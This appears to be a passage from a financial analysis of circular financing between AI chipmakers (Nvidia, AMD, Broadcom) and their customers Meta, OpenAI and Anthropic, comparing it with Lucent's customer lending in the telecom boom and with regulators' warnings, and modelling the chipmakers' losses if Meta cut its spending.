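In return, Nvidia will be the only chip supplier for the first half of the site, with 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment, and it has an option on the rest. It is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, according to *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026). Because Nvidia's guarantee helps to get the data centre built and secures its chip sales there, this deal is much closer to a chipmaker financing its own sales than a purchase of listed Meta shares is.

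In October 2025 AMD also gave OpenAI a warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares, on much the same terms as Meta's later one. AMD has promised the two customers up to 320 million shares in total, equal to almost 20% of the number outstanding in July 2026. Any circular financing between AMD and Meta is therefore more likely to be found in Meta's warrant than in the share purchase. Cape Fear Advisors observes that equity moved between the two companies twice in eight months and "only once carried a concession."

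### Anthropic and the smaller cloud companies

In November 2025, Nvidia promised to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Microsoft promised up to $5 billion, and Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, running on Nvidia systems. Some of Nvidia's investment could return to it through Microsoft, which makes the flow of money harder to see in any one company's accounts.

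AMD followed in July 2026, when it announced that Anthropic would deploy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD GPUs, starting in the first half of 2027, and that AMD had committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic "in the future" (AMD, 2026). AMD may therefore invest up to $2.5 billion in Anthropic per gigawatt, compared with about $170 million per gigawatt for Meta, based on AMD's $1 billion in Meta stock and Meta's 6 gigawatts, excluding the warrant.

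Broadcom's $63 billion leasing arrangement for Anthropic looks more like traditional lending. Cape Fear Advisors describe Broadcom as lending Anthropic the rent.

Nvidia has also invested in companies that rent out its GPUs. It paid $2 billion in cash for shares in CoreWeave and bought a warrant from Nebius. IREN, by contrast, in effect paid Nvidia part of the price of its GPUs in shares. It gave Nvidia rights over 30 million of its shares, worth $793.4 million at the time, and added that value to the recorded cost of the GPUs it was buying.

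Such companies can find it hard to raise money elsewhere. Elon Musk wrote in October that lenders had mostly stopped backing computing providers without substantial income from another business, TechSpot reported. His company SpaceX competes with these providers for funds and stands to gain if they fail. But if he is even partly right, some of these customers would have to cut their orders without Nvidia's financing.

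| Supplier and customer | What the supplier promised | Connection with hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and Meta | $3 billion for shares | No published condition |
| AMD and Meta, October 2026 | $1 billion for shares | No published condition |
| AMD and Meta, February 2026 | Up to 160 million AMD shares | Meta earns them by buying GPUs |
| Nvidia and OpenAI | $30 billion for shares and a guarantee of up to $105 billion | Nvidia is the only chip supplier for half the guaranteed site |
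| AMD and OpenAI | Up to 160 million AMD shares | OpenAI earns them by buying GPUs |
| Nvidia and Anthropic | Up to $10 billion for shares | Anthropic buys computing that runs on Nvidia chips |
| AMD and Anthropic | Up to $5 billion for shares | Announced with an agreement for up to 2 gigawatts |

Unlike the others in the table, Meta can also offer its own guarantees because it has a high credit rating. It has guaranteed the value of the data centres owned by its two joint ventures, up to $41.4 billion. In Ohio, OpenAI needed Nvidia to give that kind of guarantee.

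### Lucent and its customers

Critics of circular financing often point to the telecom boom of the late 1990s. New phone and internet companies were building networks faster than they could pay for them, and equipment makers lent them the money. By the autumn of 2000, Lucent, the largest American equipment maker, had promised customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees, equal to nearly a quarter of its annual sales, though customers had drawn only part of it. Nortel and Cisco also lent to customers, on a smaller scale.

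Winstar, which connected office buildings to the internet by radio, shows how financing a customer's purchases could go wrong. Lucent agreed in 1998 to lend it up to $2 billion, largely to buy and install equipment. When investors lost interest in telecom companies, Winstar could not raise enough cash elsewhere. Lucent refused to lend it more in the spring of 2001, and Winstar went bankrupt within weeks, owing Lucent roughly $700 million. Lucent set aside more than $2 billion that year for debts its customers might never pay.

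The lending had also distorted Lucent's sales. In *In re Winstar Communications* (2009), a US appeals court agreed that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment well before Winstar needed it, which helped Lucent report higher revenue. Lucent got these orders by using its control over Winstar's funding. The court upheld an order for Lucent to return about $188 million that Winstar had repaid shortly before its bankruptcy.

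Nvidia has no such control over Meta. If Nvidia had refused to buy any shares, Meta would still have had its cash, its advertising revenue and other willing investors. Nvidia also bought stock instead of making a loan, so Meta owes it no debt that could force a bankruptcy. Nvidia can probably sell the stock on any trading day, whereas Lucent could not easily sell its loans to Winstar once other investors had doubts.

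Demand also differs. Much of the fibre that telecom companies laid in the 1990s carried no traffic for years, while Meta says a shortage of computing is limiting Muse. This difference may not hold, because telecom executives also described enormous demand at the time, and it isn't yet clear how much users will pay for Muse.

Nvidia's other commitments are more like Lucent's. Its Ohio guarantee is capped at about 25% of its expected revenue for the year, and Lucent's promises to its customers were almost exactly the same proportion of its own revenue. This doesn't mean the two risks are equal, since several things have to go wrong before Nvidia pays anything and it is far more profitable than Lucent was. But the Ohio guarantee is more relevant to worries about a repeat of 2000 than the Meta shares, which cost less than 1% of Nvidia's annual revenue.

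The telecom crash also suggests that suppliers can be hurt even if they do not lend. Even equipment makers with safer customers lost sales when the bond and share markets closed to the whole industry. Lee's worry about scarce capital and Lang's about the debt market both concern that kind of shortage. A few billion dollars from suppliers would do little to relieve it.

### What official bodies have said

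In its November 2026 Financial Stability Report, the Bank of England described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that this made stress in one area more likely to spread, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). It also said that share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures and depended on AI producing the profits investors expected.

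Debt was a large part of the Bank's concern. The biggest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, 60 times the most the three chipmakers might invest in Meta. The Bank had warned in December 2025 that closer links between AI companies and credit markets could mean that a fall in share prices led to losses for lenders.

The purchase of Meta shares is one of the milder cases when judged by the Bank's three adjectives, "circular", "complex" and "opaque". It is circular, but it isn't complex, because each buyer pays cash for ordinary shares. It isn't very opaque either, since the price is public and both companies announced their amounts. The Ohio guarantee, the Anthropic lease and the partly secret terms of AMD's warrants fit the Bank's description better.

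The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, was reported in November to be investigating Nvidia's accounting. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*, the inquiry was at an early stage and could end without charges, and *The Wall Street Journal* could not establish exactly what it covered. Huang had just resigned as chief executive, though he soon returned. Nvidia's shares had fallen 14%, according to *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026).

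This inquiry is not evidence against the Meta deal. AFP's *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026) links the growing questions about Nvidia's disclosures to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American authorities have investigated over suspected shipments of restricted chips to China. Estrada (2026) reported in *With Jensen Huang back as CEO* that the questions about accounting remained after Huang's return. If the SEC does look at Nvidia's investments in customers, its findings could answer some of Coombs's questions.

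### If Meta cut its spending

The chipmakers already depended on Meta as a customer, and buying its stock increased their exposure to it. If Meta cut its orders and its share price fell, they would lose sales at the same time as their stakes lost value.

The table shows how large each loss might be if Meta cut its purchases from every supplier by 30% and its share price halved. Meta's annual spending with each company is invented, as are the gross margins of 50% for AMD and 60% for Broadcom. The table also assumes that Broadcom bought $1 billion of shares, which it has not confirmed.

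| Billions of dollars | Annual sales to Meta | Lost sales | Lost gross profit | Loss on shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 40 | 12 | 9 | 1.5 |
| AMD | 15 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Broadcom | 10 | 3 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

In each case, the lost chip profit is several times the loss on the shares. Chip sales could also stay low for years, while the loss on the shares would happen only once. Owning the shares therefore makes a bad outcome only somewhat worse for the chipmakers.

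If Meta bought fewer GPUs, AMD's shareholders would have preferred the orders, but they would get some compensation because Meta would earn fewer of the AMD shares in its warrant. At $400 a share, every 10 million shares that Meta failed to earn would save them from giving away $4 billion of stock, eight times AMD's loss on its Meta stake in the table.

Meta could not cut its spending quickly. Cape Fear Advisors reports that $121.4 billion of its non-cancelable commitments fall due in 2027. Some of this is not for chips, and some is not capital expenditure, but the total is nearly as much as Meta's whole capital expenditure forecast for 2026. The chipmakers would therefore probably see their shares lose value first, as investors anticipated lower spending, and lose most of the orders later. AMD's first gigawatt and Broadcom's minimum commitment give those two companies some protection, while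 Nvidia has published no minimum for Meta.

The two losses might also not happen together. In February 2023 Meta lowered its capital expenditure forecast and announced a $40 billion share buyback, and its shares rose by 23% in a day. In October 2025 they fell sharply after it forecast more spending. If Meta cut its orders because shareholders wanted it to spend less, Nvidia and AMD might make money on their stakes while losing sales. The stakes and sales are more likely to fall together if Meta's advertising revenue drops, or if Meta concludes that Muse will never earn back its cost.

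If Muse disappointed because people had lost interest in AI agents generally, other customers would cut back too. Nvidia's entire $94 billion of investments would then be at risk, and a 30% fall would cost it $28 billion, compared with $900 million on the Meta shares alone. Ken Griffin, the founder of the investment firm Citadel, warned in October that investors were "almost certainly" in an AI bubble, TechSpot reported.

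Nvidia would also still owe its own suppliers. In the October quarter, its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, which is more than three years of its cost of sales at the current rate. Nvidia made those commitments because it expects to sell many more chips, and it might be able to delay or renegotiate some of them. But if several large customers cut their orders at once, it could have to pay for parts and factory capacity it no longer needed.
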